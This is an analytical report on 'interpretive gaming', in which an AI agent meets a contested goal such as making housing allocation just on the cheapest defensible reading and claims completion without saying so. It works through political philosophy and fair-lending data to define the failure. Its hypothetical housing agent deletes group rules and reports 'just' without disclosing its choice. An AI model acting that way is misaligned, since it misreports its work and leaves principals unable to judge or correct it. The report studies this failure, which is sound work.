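# AI agents that meet contested political goals on the narrowest reading

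## Contested goals and what it means to complete them

AI agents are software systems that pursue goals given in ordinary language over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as databases, code and email. Most are now built on large language models. Some of their goals contain political words like justice, fairness or freedom, and people disagree about what those words require. An agent can pick a defensible reading because it is easy to satisfy, satisfy it, and report success without mentioning the choice. This report calls that behavior interpretive gaming.

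In a hypothetical case, a city housing office lets flats from a waiting list, using a rulebook that awards points to each household. The office gives an AI agent access to both and tells it to "make our housing allocation just". The agent searches for every rule that names a social group. It finds extra points for disabled applicants, a quota of flats for refugees, a preference for veterans, and an old clause that pushes unmarried couples down the list. It deletes all four, reruns the list, and reports that the allocation is now just.

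Some city council members would agree. The same rules now apply to everyone, which political philosophers call formal equality, and few people will want the clause on unmarried couples back. Others would say that the agent made things worse. A wheelchair user now waits for a ground-floor flat behind people who could live on any floor. The rulebook also still gives a point for each year of residence in the city. This rule names no group, but it puts newly arrived refugees last. The agent's list of edits is accurate, but council members would disagree about the word "just" at the end of it.

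An agent's principal is the person or body that gives it its goal, here the housing office. A completion claim is the agent's statement that it has reached the goal. Such a claim is often easy to check because the instruction contains the test. For example, "email every applicant by Friday" is done when the last email has gone. "Make our housing allocation just" contains no such test, yet the agent has to stop somewhere. The office could write a stopping condition. If it does not, the agent will still use one, stated or not.

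Whoever picks the test of justice settles most of what the agent will do. If the test is that no rule mentions a social group, the agent can pass it with a text search and some deletions. If the test is that households with equal need wait equally long, the agent needs data on need and will probably have to change the points several times. If the test is that no household in severe need waits more than a year, the agent may fail however good the rulebook is, because the city may not have enough flats. Somebody would defend each of these as a test of justice.

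### The concept and its conceptions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls separates the concept of justice from conceptions of it, a distinction he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People who disagree about justice still share the concept. According to Rawls, they can all accept that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the advantages of social life. They can agree on this because it leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. A conception is a worked-out set of principles that answers those questions.

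The housing agent interpreted "arbitrary distinction" as "any distinction that names a group". A councillor who wants points for disability interprets it differently, because they think a need for step-free access is a difference that should count. Rawls concedes that separating concept from conceptions "settles no important questions". The separation doesn't determine which conception the agent should use, but it does show that the agent used one.

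What the agent owed the office depends on the kind of instruction it received. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books opposing President Nixon's call for "strict constructionist" judges. Dworkin imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he could not have thought of. If one of them convinces him that an act he thought was fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered the case all along. He meant the concept of fairness and gave his own conception of it no special standing.

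A parent could instead lay down a conception, by listing wishes for the controversial cases or by telling the children to decide hard cases according to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Dworkin regards this as a different kind of instruction, not just a more detailed one. Parents who lay down a conception make their own view the standard, while parents who appeal to the concept leave the children to work out a conception themselves. The children can do this badly, because the instruction assumes that some conceptions are better than others, and Dworkin says explicitly that they are not free to do as they like. He reads the American ban on "cruel and unusual punishment" in the same way. The drafters lived with capital punishment and did not question it, but they appealed to the concept of cruelty, so a court still has to ask whether execution is cruel.

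If the housing office was appealing to the concept of justice, the agent had to form some view of what justice requires. It could properly have reached a view that nobody in the office had considered, but not by picking whichever one was easiest to satisfy on the grounds that the word is open to interpretation.

The comparison with a parent is limited because a parent is one person with one view, while a council may have agreed on the word "just" only because each member could read a different conception into it. Dworkin's child can also argue with the parent, and changes the parent's mind by making a case. If the child said only "I was fair today", the parent would have no argument to accept or object to.

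### Gallie's conditions

Dworkin assumes that one conception is better than another. Gallie (1956) had argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that for some concepts there is no general method for finding out which conception is better. He thought that disputes over these concepts are genuine, and that respectable arguments and evidence sustain them even though no argument will end them. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion.

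Gallie builds the account on an imaginary championship. Teams play a game something like skittles, without points or official judges, and the champions are whoever plays it best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height or spin. Each team's supporters hold that theirs are the true champions and try to convert the rest. From this he draws seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, which in plain words are:

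1. The word gives praise: to call something democratic is to credit it with an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders of importance, and at the outset none of these rankings is absurd.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can lay down beforehand.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of the standards they apply.
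6. All sides trace their use back to an original example, or a tradition, whose authority they accept.
7. It is at least plausible that the rivalry between them keeps the original achievement alive and develops it.

A just housing allocation easily meets the early conditions. It involves need, waiting time, equal treatment and perhaps some repair of past exclusion. One councillor can put need first and another equal treatment without either misusing the word "just", and a sudden arrival of refugees could change what both expect of the list. Gallie thought that social justice, as people commonly use the term, allows only two descriptions, one based on merit and its due reward, the other on cooperation and a worthwhile life for everyone who takes part. That seems too few, because the housing agent's reading, rules that ignore group membership, does not fit comfortably under either.

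Later writers mostly keep the first four conditions and argue about the rest. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* (2014), goes further and denies that complexity, rival rankings and openness are specific to words of praise or blame. His example is "painful". If one day brings long, mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain, people can coherently disagree about which day is more painful because they can weigh duration and intensity differently. If he is right, an agent told to choose the less painful of two treatments has some of the same freedom to choose an interpretation as the housing agent, and political goals are one kind of goal among several that allow this.

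Writers can also apply the label too broadly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002), searched a legal database and found that law review authors had applied it to bankruptcy, motherhood and textuality, among dozens of other things. Often they meant only that people argue heatedly about the subject with no end in sight. Waldron reads Gallie's "essentially" to mean that the disagreement is at the core of the concept and not merely at its edges.

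### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestedness

An ambiguous instruction has two or more separate meanings. If the office tells the agent to keep first-floor flats for older tenants, a British reader will think of the floor above street level and an American reader of the floor at street level. The office meant one of the two and can say which. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, similarly describes ambiguous statutes as having a finite number of possible meanings, often two.

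An instruction is vague when it is unclear whether it applies to some cases. "Give large families priority" clearly covers a household with six children and excludes a childless couple, but a household with three could go either way. Waldron gives the example of shades between green and blue. The office can resolve the vagueness by setting a number, and few people will accuse it of misunderstanding the word "large".

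With a contested word, people disagree about the central cases too. Waldron observes that some people consider the United States so clear a case of democracy that if it does not qualify, nothing does. Others consider it a poor example because of its low turnout, its lack of proportional representation, its judges' power to review legislation, and how little real power its worst-off members have. The two sides are not arguing about where to draw a cut-off. Councillors can disagree in the same way about the extra points for disabled applicants, which one considers plainly unjust and another thinks justice plainly requires.

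The methods that resolve ambiguity and vagueness do not work for contested terms such as "just". If an agent asks which floor the office meant, the answer is a fact about the office. But any answer about what "just" means that is definite enough to act on takes a side, because it replaces an appeal to the concept of justice with a particular conception of it. Dworkin made this point about constitutional clauses, which he said "could not be made more precise by being more detailed" because they appeal to moral concepts. The agent may still do well to ask, but it should expect a decision in reply. If it makes that decision itself, the office has reason to want to know.

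Many words have more than one of these problems at once. In *Seeing sense*, Durant examines the core vocabulary of law for polysemy (several meanings in one word), vagueness and contestability, and traces all three through the history of the word "law". Contested words still have limits on their use. Waldron notes that some statements about democracy are simply false, such as that it is a living animal. Similarly, ranking applicants alphabetically by surname is not a disputed conception of justice, even if an agent calls the result just. A reading counts as an admissible conception only if informed people seriously defend it and the words of the instruction allow it, and deleting the group rules meets both conditions.

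### Whether there is one concept to dispute

All this assumes that people who argue about justice are arguing about one concept. Gallie himself points out that a long dispute over a word looks the same whether the parties hold rival views of one concept or unknowingly use the word for two. In the championship example, one team may simply be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they may be wrong to believe they are playing the same game. Pennanen calls this the unity problem in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*. Differences large enough to start the dispute also seem large enough to make two concepts.

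Gallie replies that the teams are playing the same game if each learned its style by imitating and adapting the same model, and that it makes sense to keep a single word if competition has made all of them better players. For democracy, the model is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many different movements claim descent from the French Revolution. Gallie calls this defence "conditional in the extreme" and allows that the rivalry could sometimes wreck the activity it was supposed to improve. The defence is probably the weakest part of his account, since he admits that art has no single original tradition and names no original for social justice. Pennanen offers a psychological explanation, though not a solution, for why the arguments feel like arguments about one thing. People treat the various features of a thing like democracy as expressions of one underlying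 ideal, and this belief holds the dispute together whether or not the ideal exists.

Another doubt, raised by the political theorist John Gray, is whether a contest that nobody can win or lose is a contest at all. Waldron answers that a participant can reasonably hope to improve everyone's understanding of the ideal, but adds that anyone who calls a concept essentially contested must show that this is possible. Gallie answers that an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert. He compares the dispute to a contest between teams, in which a performance that wins over a wavering supporter of one team also makes the loyal supporters of the others take notice.

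For an agent that has to reorder a waiting list, a simpler reply to the sceptic may be enough. Suppose the sceptic is right that "just" covers two unrelated concepts, and the council replaces it with two new words. The council will still argue over which concept should govern the list, because the next vacant flat can go to only one household. Väyrynen holds that such disputes, about how to settle what a word means, can be substantive and worth having. So even if Gallie's full theory fails, a goal can be contested in the sense that competent users dispute its correct conception for reasons and not merely because they are confused. The sceptic is still right that sometimes a council has confused two things, and then one clarifying question will resolve the matter.

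Engineers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a test without doing the intended task, and specification gaming when a system satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In both cases, someone can usually point to what the designer wanted and show that the system did not deliver it. The housing agent did something that serious people would describe as making the allocation just, so it is unclear whether this is the same failure or a different one. It is also unclear whether anyone could tell why the agent chose formal equality. An agent that would have chosen it however much work it took, and one that chose it because deleting four rules was easy, would make the same edits and send the office the same report.

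## Narrow and broad conceptions of liberation and justice

Formal equality was one of several conceptions of justice that the housing agent could have used. An agent told to liberate a group would have just as many conceptions of liberation to choose from. A conception is narrow if it requires less than its rivals. Narrow conceptions have serious defenders, many of whom think the broader ones are mistaken or unjust.

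The end of slavery in the United States is a good test for conceptions of liberation because people at the time disagreed about whether it was enough. Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865, and the states ratified it that December. It ended slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. In May 1865, William Lloyd Garrison, who had campaigned against slavery for more than thirty years, proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society because he believed its work was done. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, opposed him, arguing that slavery was not abolished until Black men had the vote. Most members sided with Douglass, and the society continued until 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race.

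Garrison thought freed people still needed equal rights and expected to keep working to secure them, but he regarded that as a different task from the one the society had set itself.

Meanwhile, Southern legislatures were passing laws known as the Black Codes. Mississippi's code, passed in November 1865, required freed people to have written proof of a home or a job. It let anyone arrest a worker who left an employer before the contract ended, and barred freed people from renting land outside towns. Officials could hire out those who could not pay a fine for vagrancy.

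### The absence of interference

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gives the best-known account of negative liberty, which people have to the extent that no other human being interferes with what they do. He contrasts it with positive liberty, which means being one's own master and which he thought rulers could more easily turn into an excuse for coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* uses doors to explain the difference. Negative liberty is about how many doors are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons.

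Many inabilities do not count as a lack of negative liberty. Berlin says it would be eccentric to call someone coerced because they cannot jump ten feet into the air. Poverty is a harder case. If a man cannot afford bread that no law forbids him to buy, Berlin would call him unfree only if he accepted the theory that other people's arrangements keep the man poor. Someone who rejects that theory will say the man is poor but still free.

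Berlin uses the word "freedom" narrowly, but not out of indifference to the poor. He says he would give up some or all of his freedom to avoid glaring inequality or widespread misery. He objects only to calling the exchange a gain in freedom, because "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". People who call everything they value "freedom" will find it hard to notice when they are trading one good thing for another.

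Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, defines liberty as the condition in which people coerce one another as little as is possible in society. Coercion means controlling another person's circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, they have to serve the coercer's ends instead of following their own plans. Liberty in this sense doesn't depend on how many options a person has, so a climber who can see only one way off a rock face is still free. A penniless vagabond is freer than a conscript who lives in relative comfort, and Hayek accepts that a free person may starve. He wants to reserve the word for this condition because he thinks that once people equate freedom with the power to do things, others can persuade them to surrender their liberty in the name of freedom.

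Hayek also offers something close to a checklist, drawn from ancient Greek decrees freeing slaves. These decrees regularly granted four things: legal status as a protected member of the community, immunity from arbitrary arrest, the right to choose one's work, and freedom of movement. They left out the right to own property because even slaves had it. Hayek thinks that, with this right added, the list contains everything needed to protect a person from coercion. It does not include the vote, and he points out that foreigners living in the United States are personally free without it.

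Douglass would have rejected Hayek's list as too short, but abolition alone did not secure even the freedoms on it. Workers who risked arrest if they left an employer could not freely choose their work or move about, and the ban on renting farmland took away the most obvious alternative to working for an employer. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave Black citizens the same rights as white citizens to make contracts, go to court and own property, which secured much of the list in law. But Hayek is concerned with coercion by private groups as well as by the state, and in the years that followed, armed groups such as the Ku Klux Klan attacked freed people across much of the South.

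The economist Murray Rothbard defined coercion more narrowly than Hayek. In a chapter republished by Mises Daily as *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, he praises Hayek for defining freedom as the absence of coercion, but faults him for not limiting coercion to physical violence and the threat of it. Forcible arrests and night raids are coercion by Rothbard's standard too. Neither definition would therefore support an agent's report in December 1865 that it had liberated the former slaves. The agent would need a still narrower conception, on which liberation means only that nobody legally owns anybody else.

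MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, thinks that dividing freedom into two kinds hides what people disagree about. On his account, every claim about freedom says that somebody (*x*) is free from some obstacle (*y*) to do or become something (*z*). "Freedom from" and "freedom to" name two parts of one claim. Writers on freedom disagree about who counts as *x*, what counts as an obstacle, and which actions or conditions matter. He doubts that anyone could sort these writers by whether they attribute unfreedom to the presence of something or to its absence. A man in locked chains is unfree because of the chains, but one could equally say that he is unfree because he has no key.

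Speakers often leave one of the three parts unstated, which can mislead listeners. MacCallum says that where a society uses and threatens coercion, there is "an air of fraud or hocus-pocus" about announcing that its members are simply free. His example is a man who is legally allowed to raise a family but could not support one. Telling him he is free to raise a family invites misunderstanding if the speaker means only that it is legal.

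After abolition, freed people were free from an owner's legal power to sell their children, but the Mississippi code still barred them from changing employers in the middle of a contract. Whether the price of land also made them unfree to farm for themselves depends on whether a price counts as a constraint on freedom. The schema cannot settle that, and MacCallum does not use it to choose between the competing views. It does show that "we have liberated them" is incomplete until someone specifies what they are free from and what they are free to do. Others can then check whether the claim is true.

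### Power that nobody uses

Few people would call a slave free, even if his kindly master never interfered with him. The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that freedom is non-domination, which means not living under the power of another person's will. In Prospect's interview *Just freedom*, he says this applies even if the other person is really nice to you. He traces the idea to Rome, where women, children and slaves lived under the rule of a *dominus*, or master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) also connects it with the early modern republics of Italy and Holland and the eighteenth-century revolutionaries of America, France and Ireland.

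Berlin and Hayek both belong to the negative tradition, but they can disagree about a slave with a kindly master, who is a harder case for Berlin. Berlin allows that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of freedom, because negative liberty depends on how much anyone interferes, not on who rules. Hayek describes freedom as independence from the arbitrary will of another, and says that a slave remains dependent on his master however comfortably he lives.

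Someone who defines freedom as non-interference can answer that a real master's kindness has limits. If the slave tried to leave, or to take the master's horse, the master would stop him, so the slave is unfree to do many things even in the negative sense. This answer applies to most masters who have ever lived, but not to one who would never interfere whatever the slave did, and in that case the two conceptions differ on whether the slave is free.

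Non-domination has its own difficulty: if people are unfree whenever others could overpower them at will, then everyone is unfree, because a large enough group of neighbors could always gang up on anyone. Defenders can reply that an unorganized crowd does not yet dominate anyone, but they then have to say how organized a threat must be before it counts. In the South of the late 1860s, there was seldom any doubt that the threats were organized enough.

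Abolition alone fell well short of Pettit's standard. A family that worked its former owner's land year after year, with no say in who became sheriff or judge, depended on the landowner's goodwill even if he treated them decently. To end that dependence, they would have needed courts they could rely on, the vote, and probably some way to make a living without him.

### Whether the poor are less free

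In January 1865 the Union general William T. Sherman set aside coastal land in South Carolina, Georgia and Florida for freed families, in plots of up to forty acres. Later that year President Andrew Johnson ordered most of it returned to its former owners. Someone who separates freedom from resources would say the families lost an important resource.

In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen argues that they would have lost freedom as well. He starts from an argument he associates with the political right. On this argument, interference reduces freedom, but lack of means does not. Lacking money is lacking means, so poverty is not a lack of freedom, and if the primary task of government is to protect freedom, relieving poverty is no part of that task. Berlin and Rawls reject the conclusion about government but accept that poverty is not itself a lack of freedom. Rawls says that poverty affects the worth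 of liberty, so the same liberty is worth less to people who cannot use it.

Cohen accepts, for the sake of argument, that freedom is the absence of interference, a definition that many other critics of this argument attack. He denies, however, that lacking money is merely lacking means. He imagines a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to travel, since she can walk to the platform and step onto the train, but staff will stop her or put her off if she has no ticket. Paying the fare removes that interference, and money generally works this way. An airline that turns away a passenger without a ticket interferes with her, just as the state does when it turns away a passenger without a passport.

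More generally, Cohen says, to distribute property is to distribute rights to interfere. If one person owns a field, others who try to use it will normally meet interference. On the Sherman land, for example, federal soldiers evicted some of the freed families who would not leave or sign labor contracts.

The other side's best reply comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He says that other people's actions limit everyone's options, but whether they make a choice involuntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did. The railway has a right to turn away passengers who have not paid. But this reply seems to imply, awkwardly, that a murderer whom the state rightly locks up is not unfree. It also means that nobody can say who is free without first saying who owns what, and in 1865 people disputed the planters' claim to land that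 slaves had worked for generations.

I think the argument is hard to answer for anyone who defines freedom simply as non-interference.

Every society gives people some freedoms and withholds others, so Cohen does not claim to have shown that a society built on money is worse than others, or even less free overall.

### Political and human emancipation

In *On the Jewish Question*, written in 1843, Marx asked what a change in the law leaves untouched. He was answering Bruno Bauer, who had argued that German Jews would have to give up Judaism before they could claim civic equality. Marx replied that they could have political emancipation and remain Jews, but that political emancipation is limited because a state can free itself from a restriction while its people remain under it. For instance, a state can stop having an official religion while nearly everyone in it is still religious.

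Marx applies the same reasoning to property. When American states stopped requiring voters to own property, they declared it politically irrelevant, yet it went on shaping how people lived. Marx writes that after such a revolution the citizen "was not freed from property, he received freedom to own property." Human emancipation would require people to recognize and organize their own powers as social powers, and to stop handing them over to a separate political sphere. The essay gives no test for when they have done so, so an agent that adopted this conception would find it very hard to show that it had finished.

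Even so, Marx calls political emancipation a big step forward, though his critics think he still undervalued it. Moorby (2018), in *Who is this man who is distinct from this citizen?*, reports the political theorist Steven Lukes's objection that Marx saw human rights only as expressions of egoism, and so underestimated both the danger of arbitrary power and the protection that rights give against it. That protection mattered a great deal to people living under the Black Codes.

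The second part of the essay equates Judaism with money and haggling, and many readers have called it antisemitic. Clemesha (2025) accepts that some of the language reflects the prejudices of the time, but reads the argument as a case for everyone's emancipation. The distinction between political and human emancipation does not depend on those passages.

Abolition alone did not complete even political emancipation. Freed people became citizens by statute in 1866 and under the Constitution in 1868, and Black men gained constitutional protection for their vote in 1870. Marx's distinction applies most clearly after 1870, when freed people were equal citizens in law but most still owned no land.

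### The same rules for everyone

The French Constitution of 1795, which Marx quotes, defined equality as the law being the same for all, whether it protects or punishes. This is formal equality, the housing agent's conception. The best argument for it is that it limits the power of officials. Hayek argues that when a government coerces people only through known, general rules, they can take those rules into account when they plan. An official who adjusts the rules to each person's circumstances makes those plans less secure. Under fixed rules, housing applicants can work out their place on the list without winning anyone's sympathy.

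Formal equality still depends on what counts as a law treating two people the same. In Pace v. Alabama (1883), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a state law that punished couples who lived together outside marriage more severely if one partner was white and the other Black. Tony Pace and Mary Cox had each received two years in prison. The Court reasoned that the law punished both partners equally. States later used the same reasoning, known as the equal application defense, to justify bans on interracial marriage.

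In Loving v. Virginia (1967), Virginia argued that its ban on interracial marriage treated the races alike because it punished husband and wife equally. Richard Loving was white, and Virginia law did not count his wife, Mildred, as white. After they married in Washington, D.C., in 1958, a Virginia court gave them a suspended jail sentence on condition that they leave the state. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Virginia's argument, holding that applying a racial classification equally to both spouses was not enough to make it constitutional. The Court also noted that Virginia banned only interracial marriages that involved a white person, which showed that the ban's purpose was to maintain white supremacy.

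The equal application defense compares the two partners with each other. A more natural comparison is between two men who want to marry the same white woman, one of whom is forbidden to because he is Black. On that comparison the ban violates formal equality, so Loving refutes only a very thin version of it. The housing agent's test, a search for rules that name a group, would have flagged Virginia's law.

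All nine justices accepted the equal application defense in 1883, and hardly any informed person would defend it now. A conception can therefore stop being admissible. An agent that learned the defense from old court opinions could not properly use that reading today, even though it was once respectable.

### Fair chances and fair holdings

A rule can exclude a group without naming it. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, whose duties require great physical strength. Warriors once came only from wealthy families. Reformers then open the warrior class to anyone who does well in a suitable competition. Almost all the warriors still come from wealthy families, because everyone else is too poor to eat properly and is therefore weaker. The reformers complain that there is still no equality of opportunity.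 The wealthy reply that they are excluding people for being weak, not for being poor.

The competition applies the same rule to everyone, so it meets formal equality. It also meets a somewhat more demanding conception, careers open to talents, under which positions should go to whoever can do the work best, whatever their birth. This conception has merits, since people who rely on warriors for protection have good reason to want strong ones, and a candidate who has trained for years has a fair complaint if a weaker one gets the place. Williams still thought the new opportunity was empty, because poverty was making some candidates weak and the society could do something about poverty.

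Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity explains what is missing. It holds that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever class they start in. A poor child and a rich child may be born with the same potential for strength, but in this society only the rich child is likely to develop it. In Neuman's summary (*Justice After Identity*, 2026), Rawls's theory also requires equal basic liberties and permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls conceded that a society can achieve fair opportunity only imperfectly as long as families exist, because they give their children such different starts. An agent that pursued this conception could honestly report progress, but it could probably never honestly report that it had finished.

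Substantive equality concerns people's actual chances, resources or standing, and it may require unequal treatment. Neuman observes that identical treatment can perpetuate unequal starting conditions, and that different treatment can be either discrimination or a necessary accommodation. He also cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that resources alone do not determine what people can do. For example, a wheelchair user who receives the same flat as everyone else may be unable to get through the door. In the warrior society, a defender of substantive equality would want to feed the poor, and might also ask why the weak should have so much lower standing than the strong, a gap that no improvement to the competition would justify.

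Nozick thought the comparison with a competition was a mistake, because life is not a race for a prize someone has set up. On his entitlement theory, a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly or received them by just transfer from others who were entitled to them. A third principle requires that past injustices be rectified. If the wealthy families came by their wealth justly, taxing them to feed other people's children takes what belongs to them, so reformers may try to persuade them to give but may not force them.

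To support this, Nozick asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think is just. A million people then each willingly pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. To preserve the original pattern, a government would have to forbid such payments or keep reversing their effects. Critics answer that people who buy a ticket do not agree to everything that large fortunes make possible, and that the next generation never agreed to anything. The example still shows that keeping a fixed pattern of shares requires limiting people's liberty.

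The entitlement theory is narrow only where holdings were justly acquired and transferred. In 1865 the planters held wealth that enslaved people had produced without pay, so the theory's third principle, the rectification of past injustice, applies directly. Nozick allowed that past injustices might be so great that rectifying them would require a more extensive state for a time. By his theory, abolition alone left an enormous debt, and giving land to freed families could have been a way to pay it. An agent that cited Nozick to justify stopping at abolition would have misread him.

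### When broad readings break narrow ones

The warrior society can feed its poor children without changing the competition. If it reserves a share of places for poor families, a weaker candidate will sometimes take the place of a stronger one because of family background. Both reforms aim at more than formal equality, but the quota also violates it. Hayek believed the conflict was general. He argued that because people differ, treating them equally leaves them in unequal positions, and making their positions equal would require treating them differently.

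American judges still disagree about this. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that ignoring race in a society where it still shapes people's lives would entrench inequality. Both sides appealed to Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, much as Gallie expected rivals to claim the same original example. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, considers the broad reading itself unjust and has argued for decades that racial preferences stamp the people they are meant to help with a badge of inferiority. An agent that adopts formal equality takes a position that well-informed people sincerely hold, so the choice alone is not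 evidence of bad faith.

The housing office cannot avoid the conflict by asking for both kinds of equality. It can spend money on making more flats step-free and still apply the same rules to every applicant. But it has to choose between formal equality and the extra points for disabled applicants, because those points treat applicants differently. An agent therefore cannot safely assume that satisfying the broadest conception will also satisfy the narrower ones.

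## When choosing a narrow conception counts as gaming

A narrow conception can require less than its rivals in three ways. It can be logically weaker, so that every situation that satisfies the rival also satisfies it. It can take less work, money or risk to reach from the present situation. Or it can be easier to check, because people need less information to tell whether the agent has met it.

A narrow conception of a goal is often logically weaker, easier to achieve and easier to verify than a broader one. For example, abolishing slavery in law is logically weaker than abolishing it and also giving freed men the vote, because any country that has done both has abolished slavery. Abolition alone also takes less work, since it needs one constitutional amendment rather than two. And anyone can confirm it by reading the law, without finding out who actually manages to vote.

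A test of justice can be logically weaker and take fewer resources to meet, but still be harder to check. Suppose one councillor's test of justice in housing is that no household waits more than a year, and another's is that no household in severe need waits more than a year. The second test is logically weaker, because any list that passes the first also passes the second. It also takes fewer flats to meet. But it is harder to check, because somebody has to assess each household's need, whereas the first test requires only application dates.

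The housing agent read its goal as formal equality, which was easy to achieve and check. This reading was not logically weaker than the conception that gives disabled applicants extra points, because a rulebook with those points fails formal equality.

An agent looking for the easiest way to finish will care about how much work a conception takes, including the work of showing that it has finished, and has no reason to care about logical strength as such. From here on, a narrow conception therefore means one that takes the agent less work than its rivals. Whether a conception is narrow depends on where the agent starts. Formal equality takes four deletions in a city with four group rules, but it could take more work than any other conception in a city that built its whole system on quotas, each with its own contracts and appeals.

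### Three conditions

An agent engages in interpretive gaming when all of these are true:

1. The conception it adopts is admissible, a reading of the instruction that informed people seriously defend.
2. The agent adopts it because it is easy, so it would have adopted a different one if the costs had been different.
3. The agent claims completion without naming the conception or what it leaves undone.

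If the conception is not admissible, as with ranking applicants by surname, the agent has misunderstood the word, and the principal can show this.

The condition about cost concerns what the agent would have done, not what it felt or intended. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes an agent that exploits loopholes in ambiguous instructions as one that interprets the same statement differently depending on the circumstances. For example, a tax rule of the form "A and B or C" can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". The exploiting agent chooses whichever reading gives the lower tax, and changes its reading when someone swaps the percentages.

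People sometimes choose a principle of justice because it favors them. In an experiment reported in *Self-interest and fairness* (Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido, 2011), two people's effort produced a sum of money and one of them, the "dictator", divided it. The two earned different rates. Suppose each solves ten problems, one at €2 a problem and the other at €1, so there is €30 to divide. A libertarian principle gives each person what their own work brought in, €20 and €10. An accountability principle counts only the effort, which was equal, and gives each of them €15. A better-paid dictator therefore gets more under the libertarian principle, and a worse-paid one gets more under accountability. The experiment found that no single principle explained the dictators' choices, because they used whichever one paid them most.

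The condition should apply only to modest changes in burden, because almost anyone will abandon a conception that becomes burdensome enough. A sincere believer in formal equality would presumably give it up if it left half the city homeless, and would be right to. The change should be large enough to make another conception the least burdensome, but too small to be a good reason for changing one's mind about justice. An agent that considers burden only to break a tie between two conceptions it finds equally well supported meets the condition, though few people would blame it for the choice. It should still tell the office what it chose.

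The agent's reason for choosing a conception matters because it affects what the agent will do next. This holds even if the agent's silence does all the harm in the current job, where the office gets the same rulebook and the same incomplete report whatever the reason. An agent that believes in formal equality will apply it to school places as well, and an office that learns this can plan for it or overrule it. An agent that picks whichever conception is easiest to satisfy may use formal equality for housing but a test of need for schools, so the office cannot infer from one job what "just" will mean in the next.

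### The definition in symbols

The following notation is this report's own. Let *A* be the set of admissible conceptions of the goal. Each conception *c* in *A* has a completion test *T*(*c*, *s*), which equals 1 if the situation *s* satisfies *c* and 0 if it does not. It also has a cost *k*(*c*), the least that the agent would have to spend to reach a situation that passes the test and to show that it passes. An agent that cares only about cost picks

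*g* = the conception in *A* with the lowest *k*(*c*).

An agent that interprets in good faith picks the conception with the highest merit *m*(*c*), where merit is how well reasons support *c* as a reading of what this principal asked for. Many agents probably do something in between and pick the conception with the highest value of

*m*(*c*) − *w* × *k*(*c*),

where *w* is the weight the agent gives to cost. Say that one conception has merit 0.6 and cost 10, and another has merit 0.5 and cost 2. With *w* at 0.01 the scores are 0.50 and 0.48, and the agent picks the better-supported conception. With *w* at 0.02 they are 0.40 and 0.46, and it picks the cheaper one. If it then reports only that it has finished, it is gaming.

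Nobody can measure *m* in practice, and competent people will disagree about it when the goal is contested. An observer who thinks the agent chose the wrong conception therefore hasn't shown that it was gaming. The observer would have to show that the choice depends on *k*, most directly by changing the costs and seeing whether the agent's reading changes too.

*c* is logically weaker than *d* if every situation with *T*(*d*, *s*) = 1 also has *T*(*c*, *s*) = 1, and some situations pass only the test for *c*. Reaching *c* is then never harder than reaching *d*, because the agent can always reach *c* by doing what *d* requires. Proving that *c* has been reached can be harder, as with the waiting list and severe need. A conception that is easier to reach is not necessarily logically weaker.

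A principal often cares about cost too. If the office told the agent to stay within a budget, what a reading would cost is a legitimate reason to choose or reject that reading, so the cost belongs in *m*. Whatever the agent saves for itself, such as steps, time or the risk of failing, belongs in *k*. The two can be hard to separate when the principal judges the agent by how much money it makes.

### A lender told to lend fairly

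*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calculates how much of its maximum profit a lender could keep under each of several definitions of fair lending. The paper uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, along with each person's race and whether they defaulted, meaning that they failed to pay some debt for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. Its hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid.

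| Definition | What must be the same for every race | What a checker needs to know | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race blindness | The credit score cut-off | The lending rule | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who qualify | Decisions, race and repayment | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The share of non-defaulters who qualify, and the share of defaulters who qualify | Decisions, race and repayment | 80.2% |
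| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who qualify | Decisions and race | 69.8% |

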